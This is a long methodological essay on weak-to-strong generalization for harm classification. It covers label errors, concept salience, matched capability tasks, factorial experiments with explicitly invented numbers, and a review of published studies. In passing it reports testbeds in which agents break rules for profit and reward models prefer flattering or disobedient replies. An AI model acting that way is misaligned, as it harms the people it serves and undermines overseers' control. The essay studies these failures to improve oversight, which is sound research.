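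Mallen and Belrose also varied label quality separately in the prompt and in the training data. Clean training labels helped a lot, but clean labels in the prompt were hardly better than weak ones. We would expect this if the prompt mainly indicates the task and the training labels teach the model how to answer. This explanation is a guess, since they did not measure salience either, and none of the tasks concerned safety.

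The quality of prompt labels does matter when there is no finetuning. Burns and colleagues got worse results from five weakly labelled examples than from five correct ones. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) shows that coherence matters as well as accuracy. It compared two equally accurate sets of prompt labels, one of them chosen by Wen and colleagues' method to fit together. The coherent labels worked better on all four datasets, by about 8 points on two sets of opinion-survey questions. On one of these, the less coherent labels were no better than having no examples. Errors that follow a pattern may therefore point the model to one concept, whether or not it is the intended one, while scattered errors may leave it unclear which concept the examples share.

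Researchers can also name the concept in the prompt. In the Redwood Research project, a prompt that described one of the two features usually moved the finetuned classifier towards that feature. In the 27-billion-parameter model, this worked well even for lying. The prompt had almost no effect on probes that averaged over the text, so it seems to have changed how the model answered more than how it represented the text. This may be why naming the concept did not make the probes work on LIAR, although it doesn't explain why prompting failed there as well.

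### Checking for side effects

All these changes can affect more than salience, so a safety study needs to check whether they also alter the student's knowledge, the difficulty of the task or the strong ceiling.

| Change | Possible side effect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Training on unlabelled conversations | The student learns new facts or better judgement | Compare probe ceilings before and after, and train another student on the same amount of unrelated text |
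| Examples in the prompt | The student learns the answer format | Use the same examples with random labels |
| Naming the concept | The new wording changes the definition | Have judges label a sample under the new wording |
| More blatant harm in the training replies | The task becomes easier | Test on unaltered replies |
| Less prominent dangerous subjects | The correct label changes | Have judges relabel a sample of the altered replies |

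The last row matters because whether a reply is harmful can depend on context. Replacing "painkillers" with "tablets" throughout a reply might make the subject less prominent, but it could also make a useful warning vague and dangerous. It would be safer to name the drug once instead of in every sentence.

Researchers who edit the replies to change a concept's salience must keep the original weak labels. If the weak supervisor labeled the edited replies again, it might react to the edits, and the labels would then change along with the salience. The researchers should also confirm that the edits have not changed the correct labels. The edits should be equally common among replies with correct and incorrect weak labels, because otherwise the student could use them to predict which labels are wrong.

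Retraining the ceiling is necessary but not sufficient, because PGR can rise without the student getting any closer to the ceiling. Suppose the supervisor scores 70%, the student 74% and the ceiling 90%, so PGR is 20%. Extra training on conversations then adds 5 points to both large models because they have learned more about the subject. The student now scores 79% and the ceiling 95%, which raises PGR to 36%, although the student is still 16 points below the ceiling.

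Equal improvement in the student and the ceiling could account for part of the gain in the 2023 reward-modelling experiment, where the supervisor did not get the extra training. If PGR starts at 10% and both improve by a fifth of the original gap, PGR rises to 25%. Researchers should therefore report how far the student falls short of the ceiling as well as PGR. If only the concept's salience has increased, the student should improve while the ceiling and the probe ceiling stay about the same.

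It also helps to lower the concept's relative salience by adding a prominent but uninformative feature, as Canavan and colleagues did. This should make the student worse if its training is sensitive to salience. If a large, measured change in either direction leaves the student's accuracy the same, low salience is probably not limiting the student, and errors in the weak labels become the more likely cause.

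## Comparing a safety task with a matched capability task

Better labels or a more salient concept can raise PGR on almost any task, so a gain on a harm task does not show that safety concepts are unusually hard to elicit. To test whether they are, researchers need a matched capability task, meaning a non-safety task with a similar accuracy gap, label quality and format. If PGR is still lower on the harm task, the matched properties are unlikely to be the reason.

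### Why the 2023 results are not a matched comparison

PGR was much lower on reward modelling than on language tasks in 2023, but the two settings had little in common. Burns and colleagues describe these differences:

| | Language tasks | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One text, often a question with a proposed answer | A dialogue with two possible replies |
| Output | A choice between two classes | A score for each reply, which the researchers then compare |
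| Source of labels | Published benchmarks, many with definite answers | Human preferences from several in-house datasets |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 1 |
| Examples per training step | 32 | 220 |
| Early stopping | Yes, using held-out weak labels | No |

The inputs were probably longer in reward modelling too. In the paper's main illustration, GPT-2-level models supervised GPT-4 on the language task but only a GPT-3.5-level student on reward modelling, so the gap between supervisor and student also differed. Early stopping is unlikely to explain much, since stopping at the best point added only about 5 points of PGR on reward modelling. The other differences could all matter, and the experiments did not vary them one at a time.

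Newer comparisons can have the same problem. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how models apply human rights to people's circumstances, no model averaged above 3.08 on harm, while the best scored 4.41 on comprehension and 4.76 on tone. One model was 1.06 points ahead of another on capability but barely ahead on harm. Safety may lag behind capability, but the harm scale may also be stricter or less sensitive to real improvement, since a point on one scale isn't necessarily equivalent to a point on the other.

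### What to match

The table lists the properties to match, roughly in order of importance. No experiment has ranked them, so the order is a judgement. All the numbers are invented. The capability task is to judge whether worked solutions to arithmetic problems are correct.

| Property | Harm task | Arithmetic task | How to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor's accuracy | 70% | 71% | Choose easier or harder problems |
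| Strong ceiling | 88% | 89% | Choose easier or harder problems |
| Audited error rate of the reference labels | 8% | 8% | Add errors to the arithmetic labels |
| How well a classifier can predict which weak labels are wrong (AUC) | 0.74 | 0.72 | Copy the pattern of the harm errors |
| Share of "yes" labels | 50% | 50% | Drop examples from the larger class |
| Number of weak labels | 8,000 | 8,000 | Drop examples from the larger dataset |
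| Format and median length | Yes or no, 180 words | Yes or no, 170 words | Choose solutions of similar length |

The two accuracies should be matched first because they determine the gap that PGR measures. Both tasks should use the same pair of models, so changing the problems is a better way to adjust the accuracies than changing the supervisor. Researchers should judge difficulty with a separate model or human ratings. If they pick problems that this supervisor got wrong, some of those mistakes will be due to chance, and the supervisor will do better on new problems of the same kind.

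Label errors come next because they can change PGR a lot even when the accuracies are equal. Researchers can't infer label quality from class totals. When Chehbouni and colleagues annotated 400 conversations from HH-RLHF a second time, the categories stayed about the same size, but the kappa between the two rounds was only 0.50.

Two tasks can also have the same average accuracy when one consists entirely of moderately hard problems and the other is half trivial and half nearly impossible. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) finds that training on easy data does not consistently help with hard data, or the reverse, across several model families and sizes. The two tasks should therefore have similar shares of easy and hard examples in both training and testing.

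Matching the tasks allows a more informative test of relabelling. Suppose researchers correct the reference labels on both tasks and then retrain all the models. For arithmetic, correcting the labels means removing the errors they added. The PGRs in this table are also invented.

| | Original labels | Corrected labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm task | 20% | 45% | +25 points |
| Arithmetic task | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
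| Arithmetic minus harm | 20 points | 15 points | −5 points |

Correcting label errors added 25 points on harm, and correcting similar errors added 20 points on arithmetic. The difference-in-differences, which is the change on harm minus the change on arithmetic, is only 5 points. The errors therefore held both students back but explain little of why harm did worse. Without the arithmetic task, the 25-point gain would look like strong evidence that label errors caused the low PGR on harm.

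A large difference-in-differences would be harder to interpret. The real errors on harm may have done more damage than their copies on arithmetic, which would mean the matching was poor. Alternatively, clean labels may be especially useful for picking out a concept with low salience. The estimate also combines the sampling errors of four PGRs. If each has a standard error of 5 points and they are independent, the 95% interval for the 5-point result runs from about −15 to 25. Testing on the same items before and after relabelling usually narrows the interval.

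### Two questions about the same texts

The two tasks match most closely when they ask different questions about the same texts, such as whether a reply is harmful and whether it is on topic. Researchers train a separate supervisor, student and ceiling for each question, using the same pair of base models. Length, vocabulary, subject matter and the number of examples are then identical for both tasks. Earlier experiments on political statements and online comments used a similar design, but without a weak supervisor.

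*WildGuard* (2024) provides suitable data. For each of 1,725 prompts with replies, three annotators judged whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was a refusal and whether the reply was harmful. Refusal is a useful comparison because people can usually recognise it without deciding what counts as harm.

The labels can still differ in quality. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) compared two automatic judges with an adjudicated human reference on the same 185 replies.

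| Question | Judge 1 errors | Judge 2 errors | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reply a refusal? | 3 | 2 | 0.92 and 0.95 |
| Does the reply comply unsafely? | 7 | 8 | 0.78 and 0.76 |

If these judges were weak supervisors, their safety labels would contain two to four times as many errors as their refusal labels. Most of the safety errors were false alarms, so a student might also find them easier to imitate. The sample is small and the confidence intervals for kappa overlap, but researchers should still audit the two sets of labels separately. They can then add errors to the cleaner set until it matches the other.

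Class balance can differ too. On another set of replies, the *WildGuard* annotators' labels split 368 to 78 on harm but 271 to 178 on refusal.

The two answers may also be related. A refusal is rarely harmful, so a student could do well on the harm question just by recognising refusals. Its PGR would then partly reflect the easier concept, refusal. "On topic" is a better comparison if researchers can find enough replies of all four kinds, including harmful replies that are off topic. With equal numbers of each, knowing one answer doesn't help predict the other.

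Even then, the two questions may require different knowledge. A model can often tell that a reply is on topic because the reply repeats words from the prompt, but it may need to know what dose is safe to tell that the reply is harmful. The tasks can therefore differ in their ceilings and in the number of examples that help the student improve on its supervisor.

### Overlap density

Shin and colleagues call the share of these helpful examples the overlap density. An overlap example contains an easy pattern, which the weak supervisor can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use:

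overlap density = examples with both patterns / all examples

For example, one harmful reply might include a threat and also state a lethal dose. The supervisor recognises the threat and labels the reply correctly, which gives the student a chance to learn that the dose matters. If the student learns this, it can recognise a lethal dose in a polite reply, where the supervisor would only be guessing.

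Nobody knows in advance which examples contain which patterns, so Shin and colleagues estimate them in three steps.

1. The supervisor labels the data. The algorithm treats the examples with the least confident labels as containing only the hard pattern.
2. It compares the other examples with this group, using a model's activations. It treats the most similar ones as containing both patterns.
3. It treats the rest as containing only the easy pattern.

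The team tested the idea on 19 language datasets, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor and linear probes on Llama 3 8B as students. For each dataset, they varied the share of overlap examples from 0% to 100% without changing the size of the training set. Students generally improved as the share rose. On some datasets they still did worse than their supervisor, while on others they came close to the ceiling.

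In the synthetic experiment, where the patterns were known, adding overlap examples, which contain both the easy and the hard pattern, helped mainly on examples with only the hard pattern. Adding easy-only examples did not help on those, and adding hard-only examples failed because the supervisor labeled them so poorly.

The estimates for the real datasets show how much the choice of capability task matters.

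| Dataset | Both patterns | Easy only | Hard only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (human preferences) | 40% | 6% | 55% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 32% | 13% | 56% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 31% | 10% | 59% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 13% | 36% | 51% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 63% | 20% | 18% |
| Amazon Polarity (product reviews) | 77% | 15% | 8% |

PIQA and HellaSwag are fairly close matches for HH-RLHF. The review datasets are poor matches because they would give a student many more useful examples even if all the labels were equally accurate.

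However, label noise can make examples look difficult in this estimate. A supervisor trained on contradictory preferences will have low confidence on many examples, and the algorithm will count these as containing only the hard pattern. Some of the 55% for HH-RLHF may therefore reflect disagreement between annotators. Researchers should match the error rates before they estimate overlap density, or they may mistake an effect of label noise for a separate property of the task.

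Theory supports matching tasks on both overlap density and the number of labels. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, studied simple image-recognition networks whose data contained easy signals, hard signals or both. Their proofs require far more examples with both signals than with only the hard one. In the low-data setting, the student could still generalise well after fitting every weak label, but only with enough examples. With more data, it corrected the supervisor's mistakes early in training, but lost most of this advantage if it trained until it fitted all the labels. Two tasks with the same overlap density could therefore have different PGRs because one had more labels or longer training.

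### Testbeds that pair safety with capability

*Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) introduces GENIES, the best-known testbed of this kind, built from 69 pairs of datasets. A reward model is trained on one dataset in each pair and tested on the other, where it must choose the reply that better follows the instruction. Some pairs change only the skill, difficulty or format. Others test for a particular failure, such as preferring replies that flatter the user, or preferring disobedient replies when the prompt offers $100 for disobeying.

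One of its scores is

elicitation = accuracy after training on the first dataset / accuracy after training on the second

The denominator is the best result from seven training methods, using no more than 650 examples from the second dataset. It corresponds to the strong ceiling in PGR, but there is no weak supervisor, so random guessing has an elicitation score of at least 50%. These scores are therefore not comparable with PGR. The benchmark's leaderboard instead uses a version that subtracts from the numerator the accuracy of always choosing the more probable reply. The leaderboard also reports how well each model's confidence matches its accuracy.

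A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on Python problems had an elicitation score of 87% on American history, but models did much worse on pairs that probed for particular failures. Missing knowledge and label noise are unlikely explanations. The score's denominator was close to 100% on most datasets, and a student who checked samples from seven of them agreed with 93.8% of the labels on average. The trained model's accuracy instead correlated at 0.7 with whether the correct replies were already more probable before training. Clymer and colleagues suggest that features common in the pretraining data are more salient, though they consider their evidence for this weak.

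These results do not show that safety concepts are special. The probing datasets were designed to expose failures, and some have nothing to do with safety. In one, the instructions ask for wrong answers to science questions. In another, the better reply is always the longer one, though it was always the shorter one in the training data. Only about four of the final benchmark's 15 difficult pairs concern truthfulness, flattery, survival or rewards. A fair comparison would pair each safety failure with an equally misleading capability task. Researchers could adapt GENIES for weak-to-strong research by having a small model relabel the training data.

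More recent testbeds compare safety and capability within the same environment. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to fly a simulated quadcopter or do customer-management work by copying either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. Both teachers were about equally easy to copy on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to copy on new tasks.

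Noisy labels probably don't explain the result, since the agents copied trusted teachers. Low salience isn't needed to explain it either. Some hazards were regions or situations marked as high-risk, so the agents did not need their own concept of harm to identify them. Slutzky and colleagues argue that the safe action depends on the task in a more complicated way, and prove a version of this for a simple control problem. An ordinary restriction, such as avoiding toll roads, might generalise just as badly. Researchers should therefore also match the two tasks on how complicated the correct answer is.

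Safety sometimes transfers well. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) tested agents on tasks where breaking a rule was profitable. Agents trained only on the task did more authorised work in new settings but also committed more profitable violations. Safety training reduced the violations on 24 new tasks, even when the wording or scope of the permissions changed. When the permissions became broader, the safety-trained agents used them and did almost as much real work as the others. The new tasks kept the same basic meaning of authorisation, which may have made transfer easier.

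### Whether any capability task can match a moral concept

One objection is that a capability task can never match a concept such as harm, because people may disagree about harm when their values differ, whereas errors added to arithmetic labels are simply wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that, to check whether an easier task is a valid substitute for one that is hard to supervise, researchers must be able to either predict how models generalise or evaluate the hard task itself. Neither condition clearly holds if harm labels are in doubt.

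The objection is right about any single match, but several imperfect matches can rule out more explanations. Arithmetic with label errors copied from the harm task controls for the pattern of mistakes. Judging whether a joke is funny involves real disagreement without being about safety. For questions that experts can answer but ordinary annotators cannot, the annotators supply weak labels and the experts supply trustworthy test labels. If PGR is lower on harm than on all of these tasks, the peculiarities of any one comparison are a less convincing explanation. If it falls within their range, there is little reason to think harm is unusual.

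This argument needs many matched tasks to be statistically strong. If harm were no different from five matched tasks, it would still have a one in six chance of having the lowest PGR. Reducing that chance to one in twenty would take 19 matched tasks. Using several safety tasks would show whether the result applies to more than one dataset.

Adding more tasks does not help if they all share the same flaw. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) analyses how many substitute goals a learner must see before it does well on unseen ones, and finds that any guarantee depends on assumptions about how the two groups are related. Similarly, twenty tasks with definite answers would provide little evidence about the effect of moral disagreement, so the set should include subjective tasks.

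When no close match is available, researchers can adjust for capability statistically. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) did this when measuring how well models identify what a user wants. On each of two sets of tasks, 39% of the variation between models was unrelated to their capability, although the evidence was borderline on one set. A similar analysis could predict PGR from the properties in the matching table and test whether safety tasks fall below the prediction. It would need results from many tasks, and any omitted property could still explain the difference.

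## Running the controls together: a worked experiment

Correcting the labels and raising the concept's salience in separate studies can give misleading results, because the effect of one change may depend on the other. Varying both in a single experiment is better. The study below and all its numbers are invented.

A team wants to know why its student is bad at judging whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. PGR is 0.15 on this task and 0.65 on a matched arithmetic task, so the shortfall to explain is 0.50.

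### Six conditions

The team runs the harm task in a 2×2 factorial design, with original or adjudicated reference labels and ordinary or raised salience. It runs the arithmetic task once with clean labels and once with errors copied from an audit of the harm data.

The team trains the weak supervisor on the reference labels, so the adjudicated conditions need a new supervisor and new weak labels. To raise salience, the team first trains the strong model on unlabelled conversations, without changing the weak labels. Each condition has its own ceiling model, which gets the same extra training as the student. The team tests all the harm models on the same 3,000 adjudicated replies.

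| Task | Reference labels | Salience | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Original | Ordinary | 70.0% | 73.0% | 90.0% | 0.15 |
| Harm | Adjudicated | Ordinary | 74.0% | 80.3% | 92.0% | 0.35 |
| Harm | Original | Raised | 70.0% | 76.3% | 91.0% | 0.30 |
| Harm | Adjudicated | Raised | 74.0% | 85.4% | 93.0% | 0.60 |
| Arithmetic | Clean | Ordinary | 75.0% | 86.7% | 93.0% | 0.65 |
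| Arithmetic | Copied errors | Ordinary | 71.0% | 80.0% | 91.0% | 0.45 |

### Dividing the shortfall between the causes

The two repairs together raise PGR from 0.15 to 0.60, closing 0.45 of the 0.50 shortfall. The share of this gain that the team credits to the labels depends on which repair it counts first.

| Order of repair | Due to labels | Due to salience | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels first | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
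| Salience first | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Neither order is more correct. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) discusses the same problem in financial forecasting. One solution is to average each cause's contribution over all possible orders, which gives its Shapley value. These values don't depend on the order, and they still add up to the whole change. Adding a third repair would require eight conditions and six orders.

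With two causes, the average is the same as what Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), in *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, call a main effect. For labels, this is the mean PGR with adjudicated labels minus the mean with original ones:

(0.35 + 0.60)/2 − (0.15 + 0.30)/2 = 0.25

The average doesn't show that the two repairs interact. One repair alone adds 0.20 and the other adds 0.15, but together they add 0.45, which is 0.10 more than their sum. That extra 0.10 comes from both causes together, and the average splits it equally between them. One plausible reason is that correct labels on harmless replies about drugs are more useful to a student that already finds harm salient.

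Papers should report all four harm PGRs, because statistical software can summarise them differently. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) describes several ways to code a factorial design. If the program codes each repair as 0 or 1, the effects here are 0.20 for labels, 0.15 for salience and 0.10 for the interaction. If it uses −1 and +1 and doubles the coefficients, the effects are 0.25, 0.20 and 0.05. This 0.05 is half the 0.10 interaction and is unrelated to the unexplained 0.05.

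PGR is 0.30 lower for harm than for arithmetic, both with faulty labels (0.15 against 0.45) and with clean ones (0.35 against 0.65). Label errors therefore lower PGR on both tasks but don't explain the difference between them. Raising salience reduces that difference by 0.25 when the labels are clean, but by only 0.15 when they are faulty.

The unexplained 0.05 could come from an imperfect match between the tasks, label errors that the judges missed, salience that is still too low, or chance.

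### Why the accuracies belong next to PGR

Adjudication also improves the supervisor by 4 points and the ceiling by 2, so the PGRs in the table are fractions of different gaps. The student's accuracy rises by 7.3 points with better labels alone, 3.3 with greater salience alone and 12.4 with both. Averaged over the two orders in which the changes can be added, labels account for 8.2 of the 12.4 points and salience for 4.2.

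Labels therefore account for 66% of the gain in accuracy but only 56% of the gain in PGR. The figures differ because PGR subtracts the supervisor's accuracy, and a better supervisor also gives the student better labels. Accuracy is more useful to a developer who wants the most accurate classifier, while PGR is more useful for studying how far a student surpasses its supervisor.

A new supervisor may also make different kinds of mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Students gained more from weak labels when their mistakes before training overlapped less with the supervisor's. The correlation was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the accuracy gap between the two models. The team should measure this overlap for both supervisors. If adjudication lowers it a lot, some of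 the "label" effect may come from the supervisor's mistakes being less like the student's.

### Test items and seeds

The team decides that the smallest effect worth finding is a PGR of 0.10, or 2 points of accuracy on a 20-point gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two students at the usual 5% significance level, it needs roughly

number of test items = 7.85 × d / δ²

where d is the share of items that one student gets right and the other gets wrong. If d is 15%, a 2-point difference requires about 2,900 items, hence the test of 3,000. This is a simplified version of the formula in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, whose own example needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference.

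The formula covers two accuracies, but PGR is a ratio of differences between three. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages but useful for more complicated estimates such as this one. In each bootstrap draw, the team uses the same harm items for every model and condition, then recalculates the four PGRs and both average effects. It draws arithmetic items separately and keeps replies to the same prompt together. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping made the standard error about three times too small on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

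The team also repeats every condition with five random seeds. It uses each supervisor's labels at both levels of salience, so comparisons between the two levels are paired. In total, it trains 20 supervisors, 30 students and 30 ceilings.

Whether five seeds are enough depends on how much the runs vary, which a pilot can measure. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents trained by trial and error, detecting a 20-point difference took 3 seeds, a 10-point difference took 11 and a 5-point difference took 43. More seeds can't make up for a small test set. With 64 test maps, the study couldn't measure one agent's score to within 5 points, however many seeds it used.

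The team bootstraps only the test items, because *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found that bootstrap intervals over seeds were unreliable with fewer than about 100 seeds. The team estimates the variation between seeds from the spread of the five runs and publishes every run.

Suppose that each PGR has a standard error of 0.04 from both sources combined, and that these errors are independent. The results are then:

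| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of labels | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.33 |
| Average effect of salience | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.28 |
| Labels minus salience | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Interaction | 0.10 | −0.06 to 0.26 |
| Unexplained shortfall | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |

Both causes clearly matter, but the experiment can't show which matters more or establish the interaction. Using the same test items in all the harm conditions will often narrow the intervals for the first four quantities.

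### Decision rules fixed in advance

With this many comparisons, it would be easy to choose a favourable one afterwards. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, recommend writing down the plan in two stages, before training and before opening the test set. In their example, researchers predicted how often people would share a social media post. Accuracy was close to 100% for predicting whether a post would get at least 10 shares, but a model of the exact number explained only about 35% of the variation.

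The team fixes these rules before training:

1. Reject a comparison if the ceiling is less than 10 points above the supervisor, or if the salience step raises the probe ceiling by more than 2 points.
2. Call a cause a contributor if its average effect is at least 0.10 and the whole 95% interval is above zero.
3. Call a cause negligible if the whole interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10.
4. Call any other result undecided.
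5. Rank the causes only if the interval for the difference between them excludes zero.
6. Call the shortfall explained only if the interval for the remainder lies between −0.10 and 0.10.

By these rules, label errors and low salience both contribute, their ranking is undecided, and so is the remaining 0.05.

The rule for negligible effects is strict because an interval that includes zero may also include a large effect. At the precision assumed here, only an estimate within about 0.02 of zero would count as negligible. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also fixes such bounds in advance, and includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model. The harm study could run the baseline with five more seeds and compare the two batches. Finding an effect between them would mean the analysis is flawed.

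The team should also correct for testing several claims at once. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies Holm's correction to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report. The effects of labels and salience here are large enough to remain statistically significant after this correction.

### The cheapest order for a small budget

Human judgement will probably cost more than compute when the models are small. Two judges who each spend a minute per item would need about 270 hours between them to check all 8,000 training labels, so a smaller team should put off the judging as long as possible.

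1. **Check the score.** Use saved predictions and recheck the test items on which the models differ. For 900 disputed items, this takes 30 hours. Stop if the corrected PGR is within 0.10 of the arithmetic task.
2. **Audit 300 random training labels and train a clean probe.** The audit takes 10 hours. If the probe is hardly better than the supervisor, find out why before paying for either repair.
3. **Copy the audited errors onto the arithmetic task.** If PGR falls by much less than 0.10, adjudicating all the training labels is probably a poor investment.
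4. **Raise salience with the original labels.** Stop if this brings PGR within 0.10 of the arithmetic task.
5. **Adjudicate the training labels and combine both repairs.**
6. **Run the adjudicated labels with ordinary salience.** This needs no more human work.

In the example, a team that only wants a better classifier can stop after step 5, because PGR is then 0.60, within 0.10 of the arithmetic task's 0.65. A team that wants to divide the shortfall between the causes still needs step 6. Without it, the team would have tested the repairs in only one order and might report that labels (0.30) matter twice as much as salience (0.15).

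If the money runs out after step 4, the team can still report that low salience probably contributes. The 0.20 drop on arithmetic is a rough estimate of how much adjudication would add.

A pilot with linear probes can reduce the compute needed for the later steps. Burns and colleagues found that probes followed similar trends to finetuning and were much faster to train, and they first saw promising results from their confidence objective when using probes. The final comparison should still use finetuning, because finetuned models and probes sometimes rely on different features.

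### A salience step that also teaches the task

Suppose the unlabelled conversations include many in which a pharmacist explains which doses are dangerous and why. The strong model learns new facts from them, and the harm task with the original labels now gives these results:

| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Probe ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 70.0% | 73.0% | 90.0% | 86% | 0.15 |
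| Ordinary conversations | 70.0% | 76.3% | 91.0% | 87% | 0.30 |
| Pharmacist's conversations | 70.0% | 77.5% | 95.0% | 93% | 0.30 |

PGR is 0.30 with either set of conversations, and the pharmacist's conversations produce the better student. But that student is 17.5 points below its ceiling, a slightly larger gap than before the extra training, so the weak labels elicit no more of what the model could do. The probe ceiling also rose by 7 points, which breaks the first decision rule. The team should reject this comparison and choose other conversations.

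*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes the general point that finetuning on good enough examples can give a model behaviours it would not have produced on its own. The extra training in the 2023 reward-modelling experiment may also have taught the student new behaviours. Burns and colleagues also tried giving the supervisors the extra training, and PGR still improved, so an unfair advantage for the student is a less likely explanation. Both models could still have learned something new.

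### An adjudicator that shares the student's bias

To save 270 hours, the team might ask language models to adjudicate. Suppose these models react to dangerous subjects as the student does, and wrongly label 100 of every 1,000 test replies as harmful. The team also retrains the ceiling on their labels but leaves the baseline student and supervisor unchanged.

| | Agrees with the 900 correct labels | Agrees with the 100 wrong labels | Apparent accuracy | True accuracy |
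|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 650 | 50 | 70% | 70% |
| Student | 720 | 90 | 81% | 73% |
| Retrained ceiling | 820 | 90 | 91% | 83% |

The student still misjudges 90 of the 100 harmless replies, and the new ceiling model has learned to do the same, but PGR now appears to be 0.52 instead of 0.15. The team would wrongly conclude that the student had been good all along and that the old test labels had caused the low PGR.

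Using models from several companies may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested one model each from the GPT, Claude and Grok families on 300 pairs of replies from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. The correlation between their errors was 0.60, which made the three judges worth about 1.4 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with an average of 71% for a single judge. Some of these shared errors may come from faulty reference labels that all three models were right to reject, but the correlation was almost as high (0.56) on a general test where the models were over 90% accurate.

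Goel and colleagues found a related bias when models graded answers to difficult exam questions. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen model scored 41%.

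The team can screen an adjudicator with a few hundred replies whose labels follow directly from the written definition, including harmless ones about dangerous subjects. It then calculates how far the adjudicator's mistakes overlap with the student's:

overlap = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models with these accuracies would agree if their mistakes were independent. If the adjudicator is right 85% of the time and the student 73%, they should agree on about 66% of replies. If they actually agree on 80%, the overlap is 0.41. The team should compare this figure with the overlap between the student and a careful human judge, since some replies are hard for everyone. If the adjudicator's overlap with the student is clearly higher than the human judge's, people should make the final decisions.

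## How far published studies apply these controls

Published weak-to-strong studies use only parts of the worked experiment. The table compares nine of them. The two with the broadest range of safety traits are the pilot by Ye and colleagues and *Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which covers fairness, robustness and privacy. None of the nine combines adjudicated labels with a change in salience on the same safety task. A dash means the paper's experiments do not include the control.

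| Study and task | Adjudicated labels | Known label errors | Probe ceiling | Salience change | Matched task | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, reward modelling | – | On language tasks only | On language tasks only | Extra training on dialogues, salience not measured | – | For some results |
| Canavan and colleagues, mathematics and online text | – (the mathematics has definite answers) | – | Yes | Yes | – | Random baselines |
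| Ye and colleagues, safety, toxicity, law | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, fairness, robustness, privacy | – | – | – | – | – | Repeated runs, usually with standard deviations |
| Le and colleagues, harmlessness and helpfulness | – | – | – | Partly: a limit on how far training moves activations | Partly: same models and method, unequal gaps | Averages of three runs |
| Osooli and colleagues, harmlessness | – | – | – | – | – | Significance tests on eight settings |
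| Lang and colleagues, question answering | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, knowledge, mathematics, chess | Partly: a chess engine checked disputed moves | – | – | – | Partly: chess puzzles of equal difficulty | Paired significance tests |
| Wen and colleagues, chat preferences | – | – | – | – | – | Standard errors for baselines |

The most common control is some measure of uncertainty. Only Burns and colleagues added label errors of a known kind, and only on language tasks, not on reward modelling, which had the lowest PGR. Probe ceilings are also rare. EleutherAI's probe experiments don't provide one, because none of the probes had reference labels to train on. Adjudication is the rarest control, and the one study that comes close to it is about chess, where a program can usually determine which move is better.

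### Unsafe prompts, toxicity and legal questions

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned small models on three tasks. GPT-2 small supervised GPT-2 medium on unsafe prompts and legal questions, and the toxicity task used GPT-1 and GPT-2.

The safety data contained 6,421 unsafe prompts from two benchmarks, AdvBench and S-Eval, and 5,047 safe prompts. The labels seem to have been based on each prompt's source, so careless labeling errors are unlikely to explain the PGR of 18%. Differing definitions of "unsafe" are a more plausible explanation. One of the paper's examples of an unsafe prompt is a request for help building a website that automatically plays adult videos, which a judge concerned with injury might well call safe.

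Style may be a competing feature here, but the ceiling of 86.3% is surprisingly low if style reveals the label. The printed safe prompts ask about topics such as music festivals and the World Bank, and a model trained on reference labels should easily distinguish them from requests for dangerous help. Either the ceiling model trained badly or many prompts are harder than these examples. A text-only classifier would help determine which.

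Ye and colleagues also trained several supervisors on random resamples of the data and combined their labels by voting.

| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 72.5% | 75.0% | 86.3% | 18.1% |
| Several supervisors, voting | 73.1% | 75.4% | 86.3% | 17.4% |

The paper describes this as a significant improvement, but PGR fell slightly because the supervisor gained more than the student. Voting removes errors that differ between supervisors and keeps the ones they share. It added only 0.6 points to the supervisor's accuracy, so most of the errors were probably shared. That would leave imitable errors and low salience as the main candidate explanations.

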